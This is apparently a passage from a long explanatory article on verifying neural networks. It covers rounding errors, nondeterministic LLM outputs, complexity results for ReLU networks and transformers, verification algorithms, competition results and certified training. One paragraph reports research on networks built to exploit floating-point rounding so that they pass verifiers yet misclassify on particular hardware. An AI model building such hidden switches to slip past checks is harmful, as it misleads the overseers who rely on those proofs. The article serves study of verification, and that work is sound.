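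Conventional programs also fail on inputs nobody foresaw, but a simple check can catch many of these inputs. A program that takes an altitude as input can reject −30,000 feet. A range check can't identify an unfamiliar photograph, because its brightness values fall between 0 and 255, as they do in a familiar one. A classifier trained on 1,000 categories will assign any image to one of them unless engineers add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

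### The network on paper and the network in the machine

Mathematicians who prove something about a network usually treat its weights and inputs as real numbers with unlimited digits. Computers store rounded versions, most often in a 32-bit floating-point format that keeps about seven significant digits, and they round again after every operation.

SoftSign, which some networks use in place of ReLU, divides x by 1 + |x|, so in exact arithmetic its output rises towards 1 as x grows and never falls. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that it can fall in 32-bit arithmetic. At x = 15 the computer gets 15/16 = 0.9375. At about 15.0000029 it should get slightly more, but it gets about 0.93749994. The result is too small because the computer stores the numerator, 15.0000029, almost exactly but rounds the denominator up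 from 16.0000029 to 16.0000038. Above 16, the numbers that the format can represent are twice as far apart as they are just below it.

A drop of 0.00000006 is harmless in most uses, but it makes a proof false if the proof relied on SoftSign never falling, and an attacker can exploit such differences. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot hold 16,777,217. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that use effects like this as a switch. The networks behave well in exact arithmetic but misclassify most inputs on a machine that adds in a particular order or at a particular precision. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable, even those that account for their own rounding errors, because those tools prove properties of the exact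 formula. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already found wrong results from two verifiers.

One response is to verify the code that actually runs. Manino and colleagues tested how well existing tools do this. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 small C programs, each with a stated property to check. For most programs, they already knew whether the property held, either from how they had built the program or from trying every possible input. The programs range from single functions such as SoftSign to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They gave each of eight general-purpose software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program.

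On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. Four of the eight made mistakes. CBMC, the most productive, was right 371 times and wrong 121 times, always by reporting a fault that did not exist. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring ten faulty programs safe. Among the four tools that made no mistakes, ESBMC gave the most correct verdicts, with 162. The paper was written entirely by people who have helped develop ESBMC, though they ran it unmodified. Only CBMC settled any of the 296 cases from networks trained for control tasks such as docking a spacecraft, and these networks have at most a few hundred units.

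Engineers can also change the arithmetic. Szász and colleagues mention that fixed-point numbers, which keep a set number of digits after the point, have a known limit on rounding errors.

### Different answers to the same prompt

Rounding also makes it hard to repeat a test. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally with some randomness in the choice. The same prompt often produces different text even when the operator removes this randomness by setting a control called temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the token with the highest score.

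In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so once two answers differ, they usually diverge further.

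Thinking Machines Lab found that the thousands of calculations a graphics processor runs at once are not what makes a network give different outputs for the same input. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gave exactly the same result each time. Many engineers had blamed these calculations, supposing that the processor adds up their results in whatever order they finish.

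The variation came from other users' requests. A server processes requests that arrive at about the same time together as a batch. For speed, it divides up long sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one scores higher. The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same set of requests would produce the same set of answers, but users can't control which other requests are processed with theirs.

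The researchers rewrote the three kinds of operation that add up long lists of numbers so that each adds in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. They measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds and the first repeatable version took 55. Improving one operation cut this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software, and the researchers expected further tuning to help. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of another program for running language models adopted the method.

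Repeatability helps engineers reproduce a failure and check whether a fix worked, but it does not make an answer more likely to be correct.

### Large conventional programs have some of the same problems

A defender of neural networks can point out that conventional software is not well understood either. Nobody has read all of a mainstream operating system, and few programs have a formal specification. Errors in rounding and number conversion cause accidents in conventional software too. Manino and colleagues cite the loss of a rocket worth $370 million and the deaths of soldiers after an air-defence missile failed.

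The reply is right about several of these losses. If someone managed to write a pedestrian detector by hand, it would lack a definition of a pedestrian just as a network does. Rounding and batch size affect any program that adds long lists of numbers on shared hardware, and engineers can control both if they accept slower computation.

Replacing a program with a trained network still means losing separable parts. Nobody understands a whole operating system, but a competent programmer can usually come to understand any one piece of it, and thousands of people can share the work. A network's 60 million weights don't divide into pieces that people can understand separately.

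Faults in conventional programs are also easier to locate and repair. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch in June 1996, and within weeks an inquiry had traced the loss to a single operation, which converted a number to a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The operation was part of a routine that engineers had carried over from Ariane 4 and that served no purpose after lift-off. ESBMC, a software verifier, gave many wrong verdicts on an earlier version of NeuroCodeBench. ESBMC's developers traced them to a faulty implementation of one proof method, and wrong verdicts on the current benchmark fell from 295 to none.

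The steering network that turned into the guardrail has no line of code that engineers can correct to fix the error. They can retrain it on darkened pictures, and Pei and colleagues raised accuracy by up to 3% with this kind of retraining. But the engineers can only find out which other outputs have changed by testing the network again.

Testers also know where a conventional program is likely to go wrong. A tiny change in the input can abruptly change the output of a program or a network, but in a program this happens at comparisons that somebody wrote down. A tester of the landing-gear horn will try 499, 500 and 501 feet. A network's boundaries are implicit in its weights, and with 150,528 input values there are far too many possible inputs to search for them.

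The usual kind of neural network has no loops, which makes it simpler in one respect than ordinary software. Morgan and Austin wrote in 1995 that it was tempting to think a network would be relatively easy to prove correct if someone could specify its task rigidly.

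## How hard is it in principle to prove something about a neural network?

Aircraft collision avoidance is close to the rigidly specified task that Morgan and Austin had in mind. The benchmark network described earlier must never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and a computer could in principle check whether it meets this requirement. How long that would take is a question for complexity theory, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size.

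### The reachability problem

Engineers can state such a requirement mathematically by defining what would count as a failure. They specify a set of allowed inputs (here, the measurements that mean "straight ahead and approaching") and a set of forbidden outputs (those in which "clear of conflict" has the winning score). The reachability problem is to determine whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output. In the standard version, each set consists of all points that satisfy a given list of linear inequalities.

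Robustness can be stated in the same form. The allowed inputs are all images whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most ε, which takes two inequalities per pixel. The forbidden outputs are those in which a particular wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. Checking a classifier with 1,000 categories takes 999 such questions per photograph, one for each wrong label.

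A "yes" means that the network can fail, and a "no" means that it is safe. Anyone who doubts a "yes" can check it by running the network on the input that makes it fail. Problems of this kind make up the class NP, in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's size (such as n³) and not exponentially (such as 2ⁿ).

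No single run can prove that a network is safe, because safety is a claim about infinitely many inputs, but one unsafe run is quickly checkable evidence that it isn't. Deciding whether a network is safe is therefore a problem in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have such evidence. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ. If they do, then in any proof system some safe networks will have no short proof of safety.

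### Guessing which units are on

Guy Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The claim was right, but both halves of the proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input, running the network on it and checking the output. But the inputs are real numbers, and nobody had shown that a failing input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which units are on. If a unit is on, its weighted sum is at least 0 and its output equals that sum, and if it is off, the sum is at most 0 and the output is 0. These linear equations and inequalities replace max(0, x). Together with the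 inequalities for the inputs and outputs, they form a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

For example, suppose we ask whether any input between 0 and 3 makes the two-unit network from the first section, max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), output 2 or more.

- With both units off, x is at most 0 and the output is 0.
- With only the first unit on, x lies between 0 and 1 and the output is x.
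- With both units on, x is at least 1 and the output is x − (x − 1) = 1.
- With only the second unit on, x would have to be at most 0 and at least 1, which is impossible.

None of the four cases allows an output of 2, so we have proved the network safe in this respect. The same procedure works for any ReLU network, but 300 units give 2³⁰⁰ cases. The difficulty therefore lies in choosing the on/off pattern, and Sälzer and Lange point out that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit. Their longer version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also repairs the original argument. A linear program with rational coefficients that has a solution always has one of manageable length, so if any input makes the network fail, one of manageable length does.

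### A logic puzzle inside a network

We can show that reachability is at least as hard as every other problem in NP by turning one NP-complete problem, usually 3SAT, into a reachability question about a network. A 3SAT problem consists of clauses with three parts each, such as "not A, or B, or not C", and a clause holds if at least one of its parts is true. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause hold. A polynomial-time method for 3SAT would give one for every problem in NP, but nobody has found such a method despite decades of work.

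Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not A" becomes 1 − a. The clause "not A, or B, or not C" fails only if all three parts are 0. A single ReLU unit can detect this by computing

max(0, 1 − (1 − a) − b − (1 − c)) = max(0, a − b + c − 1).

The clause fails when A is true, B is false and C is true, and the unit then outputs 1. For the other seven assignments, a − b + c is at most 1, so the unit outputs 0. A network with one such unit per clause can thus test a whole assignment, and the puzzle has a solution if some input of 0s and 1s makes all of these units output 0.

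But the inputs can also be fractions. If every variable is ½, then every part of every clause is ½, the three parts add up to 1.5, and no clause unit responds, so every puzzle would appear to have a solution. Linear inequalities can keep an input between 0 and 1, but they cannot limit it to just those two values, so the network needs extra units to do that.

The units that Katz and colleagues used for this purpose computed max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1) for a small ε. They meant a small result to show that x was close to 0 or 1, but with ε = 0.1 an input of 0.5 gives exactly 0 and passes. Sälzer and Lange use max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½), which is the distance between x and ½. Among inputs from 0 to 1, it reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and at 1. (Katz and colleagues published a different repair in 2021.)

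A network with a single hidden layer can therefore add up these distances for all n variables and subtract the outputs of the clause units. The total can reach n/2 only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds, so the network can output n/2 if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with 600 hidden units and one output. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether such a network can output n/2 could also solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

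Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem also stays NP-hard even if every weight and constant in the network must take one of three values: 0, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number.

### Fewer inputs and fewer layers

The 600-unit network has 100 inputs, and the problem is easier for networks with few inputs and few layers. A network with five inputs and one hidden layer of 50 units divides the input space into at most about 2.4 million linear pieces, and a computer can solve a linear program for each. With six hidden layers of 50 units, the limit rises to about 10³⁸ pieces.

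Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that going through the pieces one by one takes time that grows roughly as the layer width raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers, which is polynomial in the width when both numbers are fixed. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case if 3SAT takes exponential time, as most researchers assume. The exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs when the depth is fixed, and in proportion to the depth when the number of inputs is fixed. Deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if they can have any number of layers.

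Few inputs are realistic for a controller that reads five instruments. An image classifier with 150,528 inputs gains nothing from this result.

### Rounded arithmetic

These theorems assume exact arithmetic, but a property proved for the exact network can be false for the machine that runs it (see the previous section). One might expect rounding to make the problem harder, since linear programs, for example, are easy to solve over the real numbers but NP-complete when some variables must be whole numbers.

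For the standard kind of specification, verification remains NP-complete when the network's arithmetic is rounded. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) considers networks whose weights are already in the machine's number format. Any failing input then has a fixed number of digits, so the problem is in NP because one can guess an input and check it by running the network. The problem is still NP-hard because the 3SAT construction needs only enough digits to count the clauses and simple weights such as 1 and ½, which ordinary formats represent exactly.

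The difficulty of verification can depend on the specification language. Some specifications refer to individual bits, such as "the last bit of the output is 0", which picks out the even numbers. Linear inequalities cannot express this condition, because any list of them that admits 2 and 4 also admits 3. In 2021, Thomas Henzinger and colleagues showed that verifying rounded networks against bit-level specifications is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most theorists believe it is larger than NP.

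Alsmann and colleagues' own results show that this result requires both a bit-level specification and a number format that the user supplies separately from the network, although they attribute it to the specification language and many readers took it to be about rounding. A user can request 1,000,000-bit numbers with only seven digits, but a single input in that format is a million bits long. An input that demonstrates a failure can therefore be exponentially longer than the statement of the problem.

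| Network and arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-level specification |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already in the machine's format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, fixed-point format supplied separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, floating-point format supplied separately, exponent of constant length | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, any floating-point format supplied separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

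NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the evidence and the time to check it may be exponentially long. The linear results in the last three rows call for some caution because their proof is brief and relies on a theorem about exact linear programs, but a network that rounds its results is no longer exactly linear within each on/off pattern.

The first row matters most to engineers, because the number formats they use have 8, 16 or 32 bits. With these formats, checking the rounded network is in the same complexity class as checking the exact one, though problems in the same class can take very different amounts of time.

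### Transformers and texts of any length

The networks discussed so far have a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, accepts a text of any length. Its layers use a mechanism called attention. For each position in the text, the network scores all the positions and combines information from those that score highest. A transformer encoder, the simpler variety that theorists usually study, takes the whole text as input and gives one output, such as "accept" or "reject".

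The counterpart of reachability for a transformer encoder is whether it accepts any text at all. Engineers can phrase many safety questions this way, for example whether a filter ever accepts a message that breaks a stated rule. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove under four assumptions that the problem is undecidable for a certain class of encoders, so no procedure can answer it correctly for all of them.

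- The text can be of any length.
- The encoder receives the number of each position and the sum of all position numbers up to it.
- A small ReLU network can process the attention scores.
- Attention is "hard", meaning that only the highest-scoring positions count, with equal weight if there is a tie.

The result holds with exact arithmetic, and it still holds if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

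The proof uses a tiling puzzle with a finite set of tile types and rules about which may sit side by side and which may sit one above the other. The player lays one tile in the first row, two in the second, three in the third and so on, starting with a given tile and trying to finish a row with another given tile. No procedure can decide for every set of tiles whether this is possible, because tiles can simulate a computer, with each row representing the contents of its memory at one moment. Such a procedure could also decide whether any given program finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible.

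Sälzer and colleagues write a tiling as a text, row by row, and build a four-layer encoder that accepts only correct tilings, and all of them. If positions are numbered from 0, the rows begin at positions 0, 1, 3, 6 and so on. These are sums of consecutive whole numbers, so the encoder can use sums of positions to work out each tile's row and column. It then uses attention to compare each tile with its neighbour in the same row and with the tile in the same column of the next row. The encoder therefore accepts at least one text if and only if the tiling puzzle has a solution.

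The problem becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length, since a computer could try every text up to that length. For encoders at least as powerful as those in the proof, it is NP-complete if the problem statement grows in step with the maximum length, as it does when the maximum is written in tally marks. Writing the maximum in ordinary digits makes the statement exponentially shorter and the problem NEXPTIME-complete. Mathematicians have proved that NEXPTIME-complete problems have no polynomial-time method, while NP-complete problems are only believed to have none.

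Fixed-width arithmetic also makes the problem decidable, even with no limit on the length of the text. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem is in NEXPTIME if the position information repeats at regular intervals, as it does in many practical designs. With a fixed number of bits, the encoder can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so some stretch of a very long text can always be cut out without changing the result. An encoder that accepts some text therefore also accepts one of at most exponential length. Sälzer and colleagues' proof that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard covers only encoders with arbitrary position information.

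### Compact descriptions are hard to check

Some questions about transformers fall outside NEXPTIME even with fixed-width arithmetic. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies encoders in which each position attends to exactly one other position, and attention can be restricted to earlier or later positions. Ties go to the leftmost or the rightmost candidate, and the encoder gets no other information about position. Deciding whether such an encoder accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, even at fixed precision. EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount of memory, and under standard assumptions no method can solve its hardest problems in less than doubly exponential time. Deciding whether two such encoders always agree is just as hard, and an engineer might want to know this after shrinking a network to fit a smaller chip.

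The way attention breaks ties has a large effect on how hard the problem is. When attention looks only at earlier positions, the problem is EXPSPACE-hard if ties go to the nearest candidate, but falls to NEXPTIME if they go to the farthest. Choosing the nearest candidate lets the encoder find the most recent occurrence of something, which it can use to compare each row of a tiling with the row before.

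How hard a model is to verify does not depend only on how much it can express. The encoders of Bergsträßer and colleagues can recognise fewer kinds of pattern than fixed-precision recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one symbol at a time, but they can describe some patterns far more compactly. For these patterns, an equivalent recurrent network is exponentially larger, and an equivalent finite automaton (a plain table of states and transitions) is doubly exponentially larger. In one family of encoders, the encoder's size grows only polynomially with a number n, yet the shortest text it accepts has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. For n = 10 that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

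The compression that makes trained networks useful can also make them hard to check, because a verifier may have to unpack the compressed description first. A finite automaton, by contrast, already lists all its states, so checking whether it accepts anything takes polynomial time.

### What the theorems mean in practice

Real language models use fixed-width arithmetic and accept texts only up to some maximum length, so the undecidability result does not strictly apply to them. But checking every text one by one would be infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as still largely out of reach of practical verification.

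The theory is less restrictive for feed-forward networks, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. The networks in the proofs are built to encode logic problems, unlike those trained for practical tasks such as flying an aircraft. Many logic problems are also easy to solve. Programs for 3SAT and related problems routinely solve formulas from chip design with hundreds of thousands of variables. Robustness questions can likewise be much easier than the number of units suggests. If all but 20 of a network's 300 units stay on, or stay off, for every allowed version of a photograph, the question can be answered with 2²⁰ (about a million) linear programs instead of 2³⁰⁰. The theorems do not predict how often this happens, so it has to be measured in experiments with real networks.

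The theorems also apply only to methods that always give an answer. A sound but incomplete verifier, which sometimes returns no answer, can run quickly on any network, and Sälzer and colleagues note that even their undecidability result does not rule out incomplete methods.

Even a fast and complete verifier would need a specification of what to prove. Sälzer and Lange observe that reachability stays in NP when linear specifications can also use "or" and "not", but that inequalities about pixels cannot express a condition such as "the picture shows a bone with a hairline fracture".

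Conventional programs are no easier to verify in principle. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a nontrivial property of what a program computes for every program, whereas reachability for ReLU networks is always decidable. Programs without loops are no easier to verify in the worst case either. A ReLU unit amounts to an "if" statement, so a feed-forward network is itself a loop-free program with one "if" per unit, and a programmer could write the test for a 3SAT puzzle as a loop-free program just as easily as encode it in a network.

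Complexity theory therefore cannot explain why people have proved the seL4 operating-system kernel correct but struggle to verify networks of a few thousand units. The difference more likely comes from how the systems were made. seL4's developers designed the kernel with its proof in mind and could state its invariants, so they could prove it piece by piece. Training produces weights without stated invariants, so a verifier has to find its own way to divide the problem.

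## What can be proved about a network today, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Verifiers first calculate a rough range for the network's output, which takes little computation, and split the problem into cases only where that range is too wide to settle the question. They therefore rarely have to check all 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns of a 300-unit network one by one. A network with one input and two units is enough to show how this works.

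### Bound propagation

The network takes an input x between −1 and 1 and outputs y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). One unit responds to positive inputs and the other to negative ones, so y is the distance of x from zero, and its true range is 0 to 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.2.

Bound propagation carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. The simplest form is interval arithmetic, which stores only the lowest and highest value of each range. The first unit's input lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. This range is sound, because it contains every value y can take, but it is too wide to prove the requirement. An output of 2 would need x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic cannot rule this out because it does not track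 that both units depend on the same x. In a deep network these errors build up, because each layer's ranges are computed from the loose ranges of the layer before.

Straight lines give tighter bounds than constants. Between −1 and 1, the graph of max(0, x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its two ends, and max(0, −x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which is exact. The lower bound can use any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, because all of these lines stay at or below max(0, x). Slope 1 for the first unit and slope 0 for the second give only y ≥ x, and so y ≥ −1. Slope 0 for both gives y ≥ 0, which is also exact. Current verifiers adjust these slopes step by step to improve the bound, much as training adjusts weights.

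### Branch and bound

Interval arithmetic can also find the true range if we first split the input at x = 0. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs exactly 0 and the second outputs between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 1. By symmetry, the same bounds on y hold for x between 0 and 1. The network therefore satisfies the requirement for every x between −1 and 1.

Where the verifier cuts the input range affects how many cuts it needs. If it cuts at x = 0.5, then on the piece from −1 to 0.5 the first unit can reach 0.5 and the second can reach 1. Interval arithmetic adds these maxima to get an upper bound of 1.5 on y, so the verifier has to cut again.

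Branch and bound automates the proof by splitting the problem into pieces. The verifier calculates bounds for a piece and discards it if the bounds prove the requirement. If they don't, the verifier searches for an input that fails, and if it finds none, it splits the piece in two and repeats. It can split the range of an input, which works well for a controller with five inputs, or split a unit into "on" and "off" cases, which suits images better. In exact arithmetic, splitting by units eventually settles every problem, but it can take exponentially many splits.

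Linear bounds need splitting too. The network x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁) outputs the larger of its two inputs, so its output cannot exceed 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The linear upper bound on its one ReLU unit is (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2, which gives an upper bound of (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 for the output. This bound reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. Splitting on the unit removes the error, because the output is x₁ when the unit is off and x₂ when it is on, and neither can exceed 1.

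### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Reluplex, a 2017 logic solver by Guy Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs. It represents each ReLU unit by two variables, one for the weighted sum going in and one for the output, and at first ignores the rule connecting them. If even this relaxed problem has no solution, no failing input exists and the requirement is proved. If there is a solution, Reluplex looks for units whose output does not equal max(0, sum), changes one of the two variables to fit, and solves again. It considers a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately only when it has had to correct that unit repeatedly.

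In the two-unit example, the question is whether y can reach 1.2 or more. If the ReLU rule is ignored, x = 0 with both outputs at 0.6 is a solution, but a unit that receives 0 must output 0. Repairing these values cannot produce a correct solution, because none exists. Once Reluplex splits the first unit into two cases, the "off" case requires −x ≥ 1.2 and the "on" case requires x ≥ 1.2, and both would put x outside its allowed range.

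Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of prototype networks for unmanned aircraft and the source of the "clear of conflict" example in earlier sections. The set has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. Each network has 300 units in six layers. The researchers checked ten properties, including the "clear of conflict" rule and a rule that the network must advise a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is close and approaching from the left.

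Later researchers applied four of the properties to all 45 networks and each of the other six to a single network, for a total of 186 checks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the property held in 139 checks and found inputs that violated it in the other 47.

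Speed is no longer a problem for networks of this size, but a quarter of the checks fail. Even if all 186 passed, that would not show that the aircraft stay apart, because each property concerns a single piece of advice, not the flight path that results from a series of them. Some tools can analyse a network together with the motion of the vehicle it controls, but this is harder.

### The verification competition

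VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit, and related instances form a benchmark. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid failing input, nothing for giving up, and −150 for a wrong answer. One mistake cancels 15 correct answers, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than about 94% of the time. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

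In most cases the organisers don't know the right answer. If tools disagree, the tool that reports a failure must supply an input that makes the network fail. A tool that gives a false proof is therefore not penalised unless someone finds such an input.

Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won with 1,567 of a possible 1,600 points and no detected mistakes. NeuralSAT followed with 1,430, PyRAT with 1,228, CORA with 987, NNV with 796, nnenum with 740 and SobolBox with 593. SobolBox estimates the output range by sampling, so its proofs are not sound, and it gave 55 wrong answers.

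*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger contest, with 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344 of 2,400 points. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding an input that violates it in 1,182. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 2,279 points and no detected mistakes. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT scored 1,814 points, and NeuralSAT scored 1,726 with 94 wrong answers.

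The table gives the share of instances that α,β-CROWN settled, either way, on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP | Screening questions to chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| SAT ReLU | Encoded 3SAT puzzles | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100% | 100% |
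| ViT | Classifying small photographs with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Collins RUL | Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 100% | 100% |
| CORA | Classifying digits and small photographs | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Sorting photographs into 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
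| TinyImageNet | Sorting photographs into 200 categories | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying full-size photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 100% |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters and are the hardest in the table, partly because attention uses operations that are harder to bound than max(0, x). VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, but its benchmark has only 18 instances, and in some of them only one pixel can change.

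The puzzles in SAT ReLU follow the construction used to prove that verification is NP-complete, with up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles in 2026, so worst-case hardness evidently does not stop verifiers at this scale.

These percentages do not measure what share of ordinary photographs a verifier could handle. The CIFAR-100 and ViT benchmarks exclude instances that a basic method could prove, so the remaining ones are harder than average. But many instances in the competition as a whole are easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that tries an attack and then one round of linear bounds without splitting, settled 46% of all instances, mostly by finding failures.

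Some of the claimed proofs are also doubtful. In 2025 NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported failing inputs for 29. The two tools must therefore disagree on at least 19 instances, yet the strict scores penalise neither. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Nobody contradicted ACT's results, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image on which an attack succeeds, so a false proof would be hard to detect. ACT gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks.

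SoundnessBench, another benchmark, tests for this problem by including failures that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found 45 failing inputs on it and gave one wrong answer, its only detected mistake of the contest. The result in a borderline case can also depend on rounding, so in 2026 the organisers stopped counting such cases as proof that another tool was wrong.

### How the benchmark networks compare with networks in use

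The benchmarks are realistic for small controllers. Collins Aerospace proposed its benchmark as an example of what future aircraft systems might contain, and a finished product could plausibly use a network with five inputs and 300 units.

The gap is wide in computer vision. The smallest standard version of the original 2020 vision transformer has about 86 million parameters, over 1,000 times as many as the benchmark's version. The benchmark's designers cut the number of layers and replaced one type with another that is easier to verify. The resulting networks label only about 60% of test photographs correctly. The competition's object detector also has a much smaller core than the original and works on 52-by-52-pixel images.

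Language models are even further from the networks tested in the competition. Qwen3-235B, the open model used in the experiment on repeated answers, has about 1,700 times as many parameters as VGGNet16 and more than 60,000 times as many as the largest CIFAR-100 network. No benchmark in the competition uses a network close to that size or a similar task.

### Certified training

Many of the benchmark networks are easier to verify than ordinary ones because their designers trained them to be. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes two ways of training for robustness. Adversarial training measures the error on attacked photographs, which is only a lower bound on the worst possible error because a better attack might exist. Certified training uses interval arithmetic to compute an upper bound on that error over the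 whole range of allowed alterations, and trains the network on that bound.

In the two-unit network, interval arithmetic gives a maximum of 2 although the output never exceeds 1. Certified training would penalise the network for that bound of 2. It pushes the weights towards values for which interval bounds are accurate, typically leaving fewer units that can switch on or off within the allowed range. Such networks are easier to prove things about but less flexible, so they make more mistakes on unaltered photographs. Adversarial training reduces accuracy less, but the networks it produces are generally hard to verify.

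The best current methods combine the two errors:

total error = (1 − α) × error under attack + α × error from intervals,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. A larger α makes proofs easier and usually lowers ordinary accuracy. Melis and colleagues refine the first part by training the network to imitate a second network that has already had adversarial training. In a like-for-like comparison, this raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points over a method that copies the second network's internal features.

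Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds, such as the linear ones, consistently works worse than training with looser ones. Melis and colleagues cite research that attributes this to the tighter bounds making the training problem less smooth, so that small steps no longer reliably lead to improvement.

### What certified networks achieve

The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories such as "frog" and "airplane". Researchers mostly allow every brightness value to change by up to 2 or up to 8 steps out of 255, and people hardly notice either change. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained networks that he describes as state of the art and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test photographs for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph.

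| Allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
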